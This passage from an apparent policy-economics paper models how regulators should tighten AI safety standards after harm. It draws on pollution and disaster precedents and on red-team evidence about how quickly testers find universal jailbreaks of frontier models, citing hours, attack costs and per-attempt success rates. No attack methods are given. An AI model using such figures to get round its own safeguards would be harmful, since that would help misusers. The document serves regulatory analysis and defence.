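Enforcement of the US Clean Air Act escalates more steeply. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) examines the Environmental Protection Agency's practice of designating the worst and most persistent offenders "high priority violators". These plants face more inspections and higher fines until they resolve every outstanding violation. One Texas oil refinery received the designation in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak. It incurred double the usual fine for a minor release the following year, and left the list in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control.

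Blundell and colleagues used records of 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013 and found that plants made large investments in pollution control in 17.5% of the quarters they spent as high priority violators, compared with 4.9% of those they spent as ordinary violators. They also modeled when plants choose to invest, and estimated that ending escalation would raise pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that fines would have to rise by 519% to keep the damage the same.

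These effects are large, but they concern correcting violations more than preventing them. In the model, a plant considers investing only after it falls out of compliance, and the data measure equipment better than everyday care. The estimates also fit both a regulator that has committed to escalation and one that decides afresh each time, so they do not show whether escalation depends on commitment.

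Neither study shows what would happen if a regulator tightened a general standard after harm. In both, the rule stayed the same and the authorities enforced it more harshly against firms known to have broken it. An AI developer, by contrast, may do harm while complying with every rule, and a new standard may bind companies that did nothing wrong. Enforcement in the settings studied is also frequent enough for firms to learn how the regulator behaves. Texas inspects nearly a third of its plants each year, whereas an AI developer may never have seen how its regulator responds to a serious accident.

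### After oil spills and a nuclear accident

Past disasters offer some evidence on how governments change general standards afterwards. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers, and an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. The offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, oversaw safety, but it also leased seabed to oil companies and collected revenue from them. On 19 May the Interior Secretary ordered the agency split into three separate bodies, according to the Department of the Interior's *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies* (2011).

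Carrigan argues that this dramatic reform had little effect on how the staff worked, and that it may have put off more substantial action until public concern faded. Concern did fade quickly. Before the spill, Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those who did the reverse by 15 percentage points. Opinion moved towards the environment in May 2010, but by March 2011 growth led by 18 points. The government also tightened the rules on drilling, including through a 2016 rule on preventing blowouts, which it loosened in 2019.

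A much smaller spill had led to greater change. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 250,000 barrels off Alaska, roughly a twentieth as much. Hakai Magazine's *30 Years of OPA90* recounts that within weeks Alaska was pressing the industry to accept stricter safety rules, and that the president signed the federal Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The act set new requirements for preventing and preparing for spills. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills in U.S. Coastal Waters* (2009) reports that spills generally declined over the following two decades, even though oil imports and consumption rose, and attributes the decline partly to the response to the Exxon Valdez.

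The accident was only part of the reason for the act. Kurtz (2004), in *Coastal Oil Pollution*, points out that the act's provisions had been stuck for decades in a few congressional subcommittees friendly to the industry. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists earlier blocked reforms among the factors that determine whether a crisis leads to significant or merely cosmetic change. Other factors include how severe the harm is, whether the public sees clear villains and victims, and whether similar crises have happened before.

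Some disasters lead to no significant new regulation. In *Recalibrating risk*, the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest Hurricane Katrina and mass shootings in the United States as possible examples. A company would therefore struggle to predict how much the rules would tighten after an accident of a given size, which weakens any deterrent effect of unplanned overreaction.

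Japan's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 was slower than the American response to Deepwater Horizon but went much deeper. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, notes that both countries overhauled their regulators to sharpen their focus. In September 2012, an independent authority replaced Japan's nuclear safety agency, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In July 2013, the new authority introduced stricter earthquake and tsunami requirements for both existing and new reactors. No reactor restarted under these requirements until August 2015. A new law also limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20 years. Parliament relaxed that limit in 2023 by letting operators exclude time their reactors had been shut down, but the safety requirements remained.

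The evidence probably justified much of this tightening, since the tsunami had shown that the plant's defences were inadequate. Japan overreacted only if it went beyond the standard that the evidence supported, and the speed and severity of its response do not show what that standard was.

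## What changes when misusers learn to evade the rule

People who misuse AI models study the safeguards, try different ways around them and share what works. Let the *bypass rate* be the probability that misusers get around the developer's precaution, so that the precaution prevents nothing. The running example has so far used a bypass rate of zero, because better reviewers and quicker fixes always lowered the probability of harm from 0.3 to 0.1.

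### Three effects of evasion

Precaution prevents less harm when misusers can bypass it. If they bypass it half the time, the probability of harm at a careful developer is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2. Precaution then lowers the probability by 0.1 instead of 0.2. It prevents expected harm of 10 at a cost of 4, so its net value to society falls from 16 to 6. It remains worth taking until the bypass rate reaches 0.8.

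Evasion also makes harm weaker evidence that the developer was careless. Suppose the regulator initially sees a 50% chance that the developer took the precaution. Without evasion, harm is three times as likely at a careless developer as at a careful one, so after harm occurs the regulator should lower that chance to 25%. With a bypass rate of 0.5, harm is only one and a half times as likely at a careless developer, so the regulator should lower it only to 40%. Any penalty for harm then falls more often on developers that took the precaution society wanted.

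Harm can become weaker evidence of carelessness even when precaution works just as well. Suppose misusers find a new route to harm that no reviewer could have caught, raising the probability of harm by 0.1, to 0.4 for a careless developer and 0.2 for a careful one. The precaution is still worth 16, and the developer still takes it if it has 20 at stake. But a careful developer now faces the stricter standard one time in five instead of one time in ten, and the minimum expected distortion cost of overreacting rises from 1.62γ to 2.88γ.

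A standard written against past misuse loses its value as misusers adapt. After an incident, a regulator will probably require defences against the technique that caused it. Misusers then move on to another technique, while the developer keeps paying for the old defence. This makes carrying out the threat of regulation more wasteful, but the threat is no weaker, because the developer's incentive depends on what compliance costs rather than what it achieves.

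### Overreaction at a bypass rate of 0.5

With the bypass rate at 0.5, the developer takes the precaution if

0.1 × (D + G) ≥ 4, which means D + G ≥ 40.

For a bypass rate of b, the general condition is D + G ≥ 20/(1 − b), where D is collectible damages and G is the compliance gap. If b is 0.5, a developer with 10 in collectible damages needs a compliance gap of 30, three times the 10 it needs when b is 0.

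Assume that the evidence still supports standards costing 7 after harm and 3 after no harm. It then supplies 4 of the 30, and the regulator has to add 26. Since harm now occurs with probability 0.2 at a careful developer, the regulator would ideally add four-fifths of this to the standard after harm and take one-fifth, or 5.2, off the standard after no harm. But the standard after no harm costs only 3, and it cannot fall below zero. The cheapest policy is therefore to abolish it and add 23 to the standard after harm. The two standards cost the developer 30 and 0, and the expected distortion cost is

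(γ/2) × (0.2 × 23² + 0.8 × 3²) = 56.5γ.

The table sets γ at 1 and compares the three policies with and without evasion.

| Policy | Standards after harm and after no harm, with evasion | Loss without evasion | Loss with evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best static standard | 4.2 and 4.2 | 17.68 | 7.68 |
| Evidence-based tightening | 7 and 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Overreaction | 30 and 0 | 1.62 | 56.5 |

When misusers learn to evade the rule, overreaction goes from by far the best of the three policies to by far the worst. Losses under the other two fall, but only because the precaution is now less effective, so society loses less when a developer neglects it, and not because anyone is safer.

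The larger gap accounts for a little over half of the rise in expected distortion cost from 1.62 to 56.5. If a careful developer still caused harm only one time in ten, a gap of 30 would raise the cost to about 30. Almost all the rest of the rise comes from imposing the stricter standard on careful developers twice as often.

A much lower bypass rate already does considerable damage to the case for overreaction.

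| Bypass rate | Net value of precaution | Gap needed | Expected distortion cost | Overreaction worthwhile if γ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10 | 1.62γ | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 12.2 | 3.57γ | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 15 | 7.28γ | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 18.6 | 14.3γ | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 30 | 56.5γ | 0.11 |

If γ is 1, overreaction stops being worthwhile at a bypass rate of about 0.26.

The threat also becomes harder to believe. Once harm has occurred, imposing a standard of 30 when the evidence supports 7 causes a social loss of 264.5γ, about eighteen times the 14.58γ loss from carrying out the original threat. And the developer will close unless it expects at least 30 in future profits.

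When half of all misusers get through, some richer developers also stop taking the precaution. A developer with 30 in collectible damages used to take it because of liability alone. Now it has only 34 at stake, even with evidence-based tightening added to liability, and that is too little to induce the precaution. Evidence-based tightening is enough only for developers with collectible damages of at least 36, up from 16. Overreaction is still worthwhile for developers just below that level, with collectible damages between about 27 and 36 if γ is 1.

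Holding the evidence-based standards at 7 and 3 is a simplification, since evasion could raise or lower them. If the measures required after harm would soon be obsolete, the evidence might support a standard of only 5, and the distortion cost of overreacting would be 66.1γ. If the incident showed that misusers were more capable than expected, the evidence might support a standard of 10, and the distortion cost would be 43.6γ. In both cases, overreaction would still be the worst policy when γ is 1.

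### When evasion makes precaution more valuable

These calculations treat a bypass as permanent. But precaution in the running example includes fixing known weaknesses quickly, which is useful only because misusers find weaknesses.

Suppose that misusers find 10 weaknesses a year, and that each adds 0.001 to the probability of harm for every day it stays open. A developer that takes 30 days over each repair then has a probability of harm of roughly 10 × 30 × 0.001 = 0.3, and one that takes 10 days has a probability of 0.1, as in the original example. If misusers improve and find 15 weaknesses a year, these probabilities rise to 0.45 and 0.15, so quick repair lowers the probability by 0.3 instead of 0.2. If quick repair still costs 4, its net value to society rises from 16 to 26.

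The developer's incentive also grows, because it now needs only 4/0.3, or about 13.3, at stake to take the precaution. A developer with 10 in collectible damages still neglects the precaution under a static standard, but under an adaptive standard the evidence-based gap of 4 raises its stake to 14, which is enough. Evasion therefore strengthens the case for an adaptive standard, and the regulator no longer needs to overreact to induce precaution.

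This depends on how repair costs grow. A team on duty around the clock may cost about the same whether it handles 10 weaknesses or 15. But if each repair needs its own staff and testing, the cost rises from 4 to 6. The developer then again needs 20 at stake before it will take the precaution, so the regulator faces the same problem as at the start, even though the precaution is now worth more to society.

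Evasion therefore weakens the incentive for precaution if it raises the probability of harm more at careful developers than at careless ones, as a permanent bypass does. It strengthens the incentive if it raises that probability more at careless developers, because they leave weaknesses open for longer.

The pessimistic case clearly applies to models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can run a copy of such a model, and the developer can't repair that copy, so tightening the standard after harm can affect only the developer's next model. For models that developers run on their own computers, whether the pessimistic case applies depends on how long safeguards last and how quickly developers repair them.

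### How long safeguards last

The fullest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose experts try to defeat developers' safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its testers found a universal bypass, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they had tested. But the effort required had grown. An expert needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from one leading model, and more than seven hours to get it from another released six months later. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

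Progress was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and concluded that resistance depends mostly on the effort and money the developer puts into defences.

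That conclusion matters for the theory because it means that developers partly choose the bypass rate, through work that outsiders cannot easily see. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, supports this. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were under $300 each. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal bypass below an estimated $14,000. The estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold between rival companies selling similar products at the same time.

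Defences that hold one month may be much weaker the next. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that by January 2026 testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on one set of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal bypass. In February, AISI developed a stronger general method of attack, and in April it needed only six hours to find a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Because GPT-5.5 is another company's model, this does not show that Anthropic's defences had failed, but it does suggest that a regulator should not rely on a test result for long.

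According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI also found universal bypasses for cyber misuse in the next model, in every round of testing and often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one before the July launch, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

Expert testing times measure the bypass rate only indirectly. AISI's testers could see OpenAI's exact policies and its monitoring system's reasoning, so the tests make evasion look easier than it is for real misusers, who can't see either. But there are many misusers, and they have months instead of hours, so the tests may also understate how often some of them will succeed.

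Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes closer to providing the data the model requires. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, estimates the chance that a single attempt breaks an AI system's safeguards. In November 2026, its estimates for chemical misuse were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Both are far below a bypass rate of 0.5, but misusers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, a misuser would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 against Gemini 4 Neon.

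Real attempts are not independent, because misusers learn from each failure and each failure also gives the developer a chance to notice and close the account. A developer that closes suspicious accounts after five attempts would limit a misuser's chance of success to about 7% for the first model and 25% for the second, at least until the misuser opened another account. The reviewers in the running example can therefore lower the bypass rate without improving the model.

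Safeguards that eventually fail can still be worth having because they delay misuse. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which others can prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. A software company, for example, might use it to fix flaws that misusers would otherwise exploit. A rule that counted every bypass as a complete failure would give developers no credit for the delay.

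### How fast developers repair them

Developers repair weaknesses, and their reports describe some large improvements. One attack that OpenAI found by automated search succeeded 10% of the time against an early version of GPT-5.6's safeguards and never succeeded after the company strengthened them. Four private testing firms started work on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI states it had dealt with all their findings by the launch on 9 July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber bypasses, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tests new models against earlier bypasses to keep old weaknesses from returning.

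These figures are encouraging, but they come mainly from the weeks before a launch, when a company has a strong incentive to work quickly and can postpone the release if it needs more time. They also measure success against known attacks. Even if a company reduces one attack's success rate to zero, testers could soon find a similar attack, as AISI expected.

Practice after launch is harder to judge. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers, writes from that experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. He says the companies listen to reports of bypasses but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repair and do not guarantee that they will act. The speed of repair is therefore still a precaution that outsiders mostly cannot observe. OpenAI has a round-the-clock rapid-response programme, and Anthropic has announced a team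 to monitor reports at all hours, but the existence of these teams does not show how much authority they have to interrupt a profitable service.

Repairs also burden legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work on defending computer systems. This burden is part of the example's distortion cost, and it grows if developers add a new filter after each incident without ever removing old ones.

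### A government response to a bypass

In June 2026, the US government reacted to a safeguard bypass much more strongly than the developer, Anthropic, thought the evidence warranted. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against cyber misuse. Three days later, after Amazon researchers had found a way around some of them, the government barred foreign nationals from using the model and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

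The two sides disagree about the order of events. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and said that other public models could find the same software flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would in effect stop all new releases.

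If Sacks's account is right, the order led to a fix that a request had not. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It will prevent less misuse if misusers switch to other techniques, but programmers will still have these harmless requests flagged until Anthropic refines it.

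Whether this was an overreaction depends on how dangerous the bypass was, which remains disputed. Either way, the order is a poor model for an adaptive standard because it responded to the discovery of a bypass rather than to harm. AISI has found universal bypasses in every system it has tested, so a rule that tightened whenever experts found one would affect careful and careless developers almost equally. Suppose experts were certain to find a bypass if a developer was careless and 95% likely to find one if it was careful. A precaution costing 4 would then lower the chance of tighter rules by only 0.05, so the developer would take it only if tighter rules would cost it at least 80.

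A rule could distinguish between developers better if it responded only to severe bypasses. CNAS proposes that the government judge a bypass by how many kinds of request it works for, whether it keeps working through long tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is and how many people could use it. The official response would range from a simple repair to withdrawal of the model, depending on severity. Anthropic has proposed a similar scale with several other companies. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common rating system in November.

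A shared scale would make the government's response more predictable, but developers could dispute its ratings. If a severe rating triggered costly requirements, a developer would benefit from arguing that a bypass was minor, and it would usually know more about its model than the official deciding the case.

### Measures, results and response times

How quickly a standard loses its value depends on whether it names particular measures, requires a result or sets a time limit for responding to problems.

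FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists specific defences, all of which some developers already use. Such a standard is easy to check, and it could do a lot of good where one company neglects what its rivals do routinely. But misusers also learn which defences to expect, and the standard gives a developer that has installed them all no reason to improve further.

A rule that requires a result does not become obsolete in the same way. Suppose a regulator demanded that testers be unable to find a universal bypass for less than $14,000. The same model might pass in January and fail in July because attackers had become more skilled. The developer would then have to improve its safeguards, even though the rule had not changed and no harm had occurred. The test would also reveal some of the developer's otherwise hidden precaution, since good reviewers and quick repairs make a model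 more expensive to misuse.

The regulator then depends on its testers. If they are less inventive than the misusers, models that are easy to abuse will meet the standard. If they repeat the same tests, developers will prepare for those tests. A model that refused every request would pass every test, so a sensible standard would also limit how often safeguards block legitimate users.

A regulator can set a time limit without predicting how misusers will attack. There is a precedent in software security, where people who discover a flaw usually give the software's maker time to repair it before they publish the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change was a response to AI's growing ability to find flaws, and it was made without waiting for a particular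 accident. However, the policy covers flaws in software, not the safeguards of AI models.

A regulator could use a time limit to directly require a given speed of repair for AI safeguards. In the example with 10 weaknesses a year, a reliably enforced limit of 10 days would reduce the probability of harm to 0.1 without threatening to tighten the rules later. But the limit would be difficult to enforce. A software flaw is usually in a particular piece of code, and others can check whether the maker has corrected it. An AI developer, however, can block the exact technique in a report within a day and leave close variants working. It can also delay the start of the time limit by disputing that the report describes a real weakness.

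A regulator could combine the approaches by requiring a repair within a fixed time and then having independent testers spend, say, a day looking for variants. The regulator could then see more of the developer's precautions and would need threats to induce fewer of them. This would work only for models the developer can still change.

### Firms that learn to game a rule

Firms may learn to evade a standard too. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates what happens when regulators make rules precise enough for a computer to check. Precision helps honest firms comply, but it also lets every firm see exactly how much risk it can take without being penalized.

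Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. In every period, each firm chooses one of seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Firms learn by trial and error which strategies are profitable and copy successful competitors. The simulation compares five kinds of regulation, with 30 runs of each, and reports averages for the last 30% of each run. Conduct counts as close to the legal threshold if it complies by only a small margin.

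| Regulation | Share of firms close to the threshold | Consumer harm (index) | Amount of rule change (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous fixed rules | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Computable fixed rules | 0.411 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Computable adaptive rules | 0.409 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Adaptive rules with random audits and outcome checks | 0.380 | 0.177 | 0.200 |

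Making the fixed rules computable moved more firms close to the threshold and increased harm. Letting the rules adapt to harm and to crowding near the threshold reduced harm by about 4%, but firms stayed about as close to the threshold (the difference between 0.411 and 0.409 is too small to distinguish from chance variation between runs). When the threshold moved, many firms found the new one and stayed close to it.

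The most effective addition was a check on outcomes, which let the regulator intervene when a firm seemed to be causing harm even if it followed the rules. In a smaller set of runs, removing this check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element from audits raised it only to 0.179. Without the check, more audits did little to reduce harm. These findings support standards that require results, if the regulator can observe harm reasonably well.

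In the simulation, the ambiguous fixed rule led to slightly less harm than even the most elaborate adaptive design. Firms that do not know where the legal limit is stay further from it. Ambiguity also causes problems that the simulation does not measure, such as inconsistent decisions and legal disputes, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a more responsive rule is better.

All these numbers come from behaviour assumed in the simulation, not from real companies, so they show that such a pattern can arise but not how common or large it is. The simulation also has firms doing the evading, whereas the bypass rate concerns third parties. A firm that games a rule profits from doing so and might stop if the penalty were high enough. Misusers face no penalty when a regulator tightens a developer's standard, and the developer may already be trying hard to stop them. The simulation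 is more relevant to a developer that tunes its safeguards to the official tests and neglects attacks the tests omit.

It is also a weak test of whether the threat of tighter rules leads firms to take more precautions, because the adaptive rules respond to total harm across the market, and one firm among 80 can do little to change that total.

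## When one developer's accident tightens the rule for all

When 80 firms share a standard, one firm can do little to affect whether it tightens, and the problem is already serious with five. If one developer's model does harm and the regulator tightens the standard for all five, the other four face a stricter rule because of an accident they did not cause. Each of them also knows that its own care may not prevent the standard from tightening.

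### Five developers under one standard

Suppose five identical developers face the original choice, without evasion. Each can spend 4 to lower its own probability of harm from 0.3 to 0.1, and 10 can be collected from any developer that does harm. One standard covers all five and tightens if any of them has an accident.

A developer's precaution now affects the standard only when none of the other four does harm. If they are all careful, the probability of that is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The precaution therefore lowers the chance of tightening by 0.2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.131 instead of 0.2. It still saves the developer 2 in expected damages, so the developer takes it if

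2 + 0.131 × G ≥ 4, which means G ≥ 15.2.

A developer on its own needed a compliance gap of only 10. With ten developers, the gap would have to be about 26.

These figures assume that the rivals are careful. If the other four neglect the precaution, the standard will probably tighten anyway, and the fifth developer's care lowers the chance of tightening by only 0.2 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.048. The gap would then have to be about 42 for that developer to take the precaution. A gap slightly above 15.2 can therefore lead to two stable outcomes, one where all five developers are careful and one where none are, depending on what each expects the others to do.

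With a gap of 10, the developers have a free-rider problem. Each would be 2.2 better off if all five took the precaution than if none did, but any one of them could then gain 0.7 by dropping it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout predicts the same problem for frontier AI. He expects developers to take far too little care, because one careless developer could devastate the whole industry while its competitors bore most of the losses.

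Shared tightening also makes overreaction more expensive. Even if all five developers are careful, at least one has an accident 41% of the time. If the evidence still supports standards costing 7 after harm and 3 after no harm, the cheapest way to create the necessary gap is to set the standards at 15.2 and 0. The expected distortion cost is then 16.6γ per developer, about ten times the original 1.62γ, and overreaction is worthwhile only if γ is below about 0.97, instead of 9.9.

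### What happened to chemical companies

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King studied how the disaster changed the effect of one chemical company's accidents on the others in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). They measured how other companies' share prices moved in the five days after each of 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000.

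Before Bhopal, an accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3% on average. In the five years after Bhopal, the average loss was about 1.1%. The company that had the accident lost about 1.4% on average over the whole period, so for those five years its rivals lost nearly as much as it did. These losses reflect how investors expected customers and insurers to react, as well as regulators.

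The industry responded with a joint programme, Responsible Care. After it began in 1989, one company's accident caused its rivals only negligible losses. Yet earlier studies had found that members cut pollution no faster than non-members. Barnett and King suggest the programme worked by reassuring people. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, advertised heavily and supplied information quickly after accidents. AI developers facing collective punishment might likewise find it cheaper to calm the reaction to accidents than to prevent them.

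### When a stricter rule helps a competitor

Some developers may even gain from a stricter standard. A developer that can meet it cheaply will win customers if its rivals have to raise prices or withdraw products. Suppose tightening costs one of the five developers 15.2 but brings it new business worth 20, leaving it 4.8 better off. Its own precaution makes tightening less likely. That precaution still saves it 2 in damages but costs it about 0.6 in expected business, so the threat of tightening weakens the incentive that liability provided.

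Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, explains why such a firm might try to bring about stricter rules. In his model, two firms can use either a dirty technology or a cleaner, more expensive one, which one of them can use at lower cost. The government wants to require the clean technology only if it is cheap enough, but it does not know the cost and would not require it without new information. The lower-cost firm can voluntarily adopt the clean technology at a loss to show that the cost is low. If the government then requires both firms to use it, the first firm can recover its loss at its rival's expense.

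In one of his numerical examples, no buyer would pay more than 1, and the clean technology adds 0.125 to one firm's unit cost and 0.375 to the other's. Requiring the technology raises the first firm's profit by about 27%, despite its higher costs, and cuts the second's by about 86%.

The strategy is profitable only if the firm cares enough about future profits. A firm that cares a great deal about them may sometimes adopt the technology even when the cost is high, to mislead the government into a rule that does more harm than good. Denicolò cites two cases that fit his theory. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol and supported strict Californian fuel rules that its trade association opposed. DuPont, which held patents on substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals, broke with other producers and lobbied for tighter limits.

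These firms did the opposite of what the ratchet effect predicts, because their rivals would face the stricter standard too and would suffer more. The same motive can lead developers to adopt more safeguards than the law requires, but only safeguards that the government can see, since hidden ones send it no signal.

If the regulator tightens the standard only for the developer that caused the harm, competition instead makes the threat stronger. Customers can move to rivals under the laxer standard, which adds to that developer's loss.

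### Where the rule falls in the supply chain

One company may train a general model that another adapts for a particular use, such as medical screening. If the adapted product harms a patient, a regulator may tighten the rules only for the company that adapted it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such a rule can make the product less safe.

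In the simplest version of the model, the general developer brings the technology to some level of safety, and the specialist then decides how much to add. Each pays for its own improvement, and the cost rises with the square of that improvement. They share the revenue, which increases with the final level of safety. In the basic numerical case, where they split the revenue equally, the general developer reaches a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5.

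Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the product would have reached without the rule. The general developer now knows that the specialist must meet this minimum whatever it starts with. If the equal split continues, the general developer does best by contributing nothing. The specialist does all the work and barely makes a profit, and safety falls to 0.49. A weaker rule can reduce safety even more. By the same formulas, a minimum just above 0.375 would reduce it by about a quarter.

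Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum safety requirement reduces safety whenever the two companies share the revenue and costs take this form. A minimum can only have this effect if it applies to the specialist alone and is below the safety level the companies would reach without regulation.

Suitable rules for both companies can make everyone better off. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Each company wants the other to contribute more but can't rely on a promise to do so, and the rules make such promises binding.

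The model contains no accidents or hidden precaution, and it assumes customers pay more for safer products. It matters for deciding whom an adaptive standard should cover, because a slightly stricter rule for only the company whose product did harm may lead the company that built the underlying AI model to do less about safety.

### Social media platforms

Social media platforms raised much the same problem before frontier AI did. Other people write the disinformation and commit any violence that follows, while outsiders cannot tell how hard a platform tries to stop it. In *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort*, Khan and Wright judge strict liability impractical because the link between a platform and an event such as the 2021 attack on the US Capitol is too loose. They instead model a public standard of effort that weakens over time, as people who write disinformation learn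 to get around it, and rises after harm.

They prove that fines for breaching a fixed standard, however large, cannot induce more effort than the standard requires. A standard that rises after harm can, because the platform makes extra effort to avoid the stricter requirement. But to induce the socially best level of effort, the standard must rise above that level after harm. If it rose only to that level, a platform already making that much effort would lose nothing when harm occurred.

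Harm in this model reveals nothing new about the danger, so demanding more than the best level of precaution after harm occurs is overreaction. The result is a direct proof that an adaptive standard must overreact, and it is closer to the case of AI than the contract Biais and colleagues derived. The proof depends on the platform paying no damages, whereas in the running example damages and evidence-based tightening can together be enough.

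The proof also applies to an AI developer that would escape liability for what its users do, but two of its assumptions fit less well. Khan and Wright assume that the platform can always update its defences to keep up with its opponents, so evasion weakens the public standard without making the platform's own effort less effective. They also model only one platform, so the public can react to harm without working out which company was responsible.

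### Harm that nobody can trace

When there are several developers, the regulator must either trace the harm or decide what to do without tracing it. Dillbary and Miceli (2023) observe in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* that when evidence points to a few suspects, society has to choose whether to punish all, some or none of them. The US government chose all when it could not establish which chemical companies had filled toxic waste dumps. According to Barnett and King, it charged every chemical producer a fee towards the clean-up.

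If a misuser used a developer's own service, account records may identify the model, as they did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Tracing is harder if the misuser combined several models or the harm appeared much later. When nobody can trace the harm, victims also have no developer to sue, so collectible damages in the five-developer example fall from 10 to 0 and the gap has to rise from 15.2 to 30.5. The expected distortion cost is then about 116γ per developer, so overreaction is worthwhile only if γ is below 0.14.

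Tracing an accident to a developer is even harder when the model's weights are public. People can run the model on their own computers, so the developer has no user accounts to inspect, and they can modify it until its origin is unclear. Even if investigators identify the developer, the regulator cannot recall the copies by tightening the standard.

Old copies also weaken the incentives of other developers. Suppose copies already in circulation have a 0.3 chance of causing harm that would tighten the standard for everyone. They have the same effect as a sixth developer that is always careless, raising the gap the other five need from 15.2 to 21.8. The regulator could avoid this by ignoring harm from old copies when it decides whether to tighten, but only if it could tell which harm came from them.

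### Tightening for one firm or for all

When the regulator can trace the harm, it can choose which developers face the stricter standard. Suppose an accident at one developer reveals a danger common to all five. The evidence then supports a standard of 7 for all of them after any accident and 3 otherwise. The table compares three policies that induce the precaution when 10 can be collected from each developer, each with its cheapest standards.

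| Policy | Standard for a developer that did harm | Standard for the others after its accident | Standard after no accident | Distortion cost per developer | Worthwhile if γ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten equally for all | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0 | 16.6γ | 0.97 |
| Tighten only for the responsible developer | 13.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.07γ | 3.9 |
| Tighten for all, but much more for the responsible developer | 13.6 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 2.45γ | 6.5 |

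The third policy costs the least because it separates the two reasons for tightening. All five developers respond to what the accident revealed, while most of the overreaction falls on the one that could have prevented it. The policy is also less sensitive to a developer's pessimism about its rivals. If a developer expected the other four to be careless, the regulator could still induce precaution by adding about 1.7 to the standard for a developer that did harm. Under equal tightening, the regulator would have to raise the gap from 15.2 to about 42.

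If the accident revealed a danger specific to one developer, the regulator would have no reason to tighten the standard for the others. The original one-firm example would then apply to each developer, with a distortion cost of 1.62γ.

Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, reach a similar conclusion about fines. In their model, one offender hides in a group, and the authorities can fine a single suspect or everyone. If the authorities cannot tell who did it, fining one of five people at random deters the offender just as much as fining all five, provided the single fine is five times as large. If they can investigate effectively, individual punishment is better. Group punishment is never better for deterrence, but it may be preferable when detection is poor and the aim is to make sure the offender pays.

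An AI developer may be unable to pay a fine five times as large, and a standard that strict may put it out of business. Tightening the standard for every developer might then be the only remaining threat, though an expensive one.

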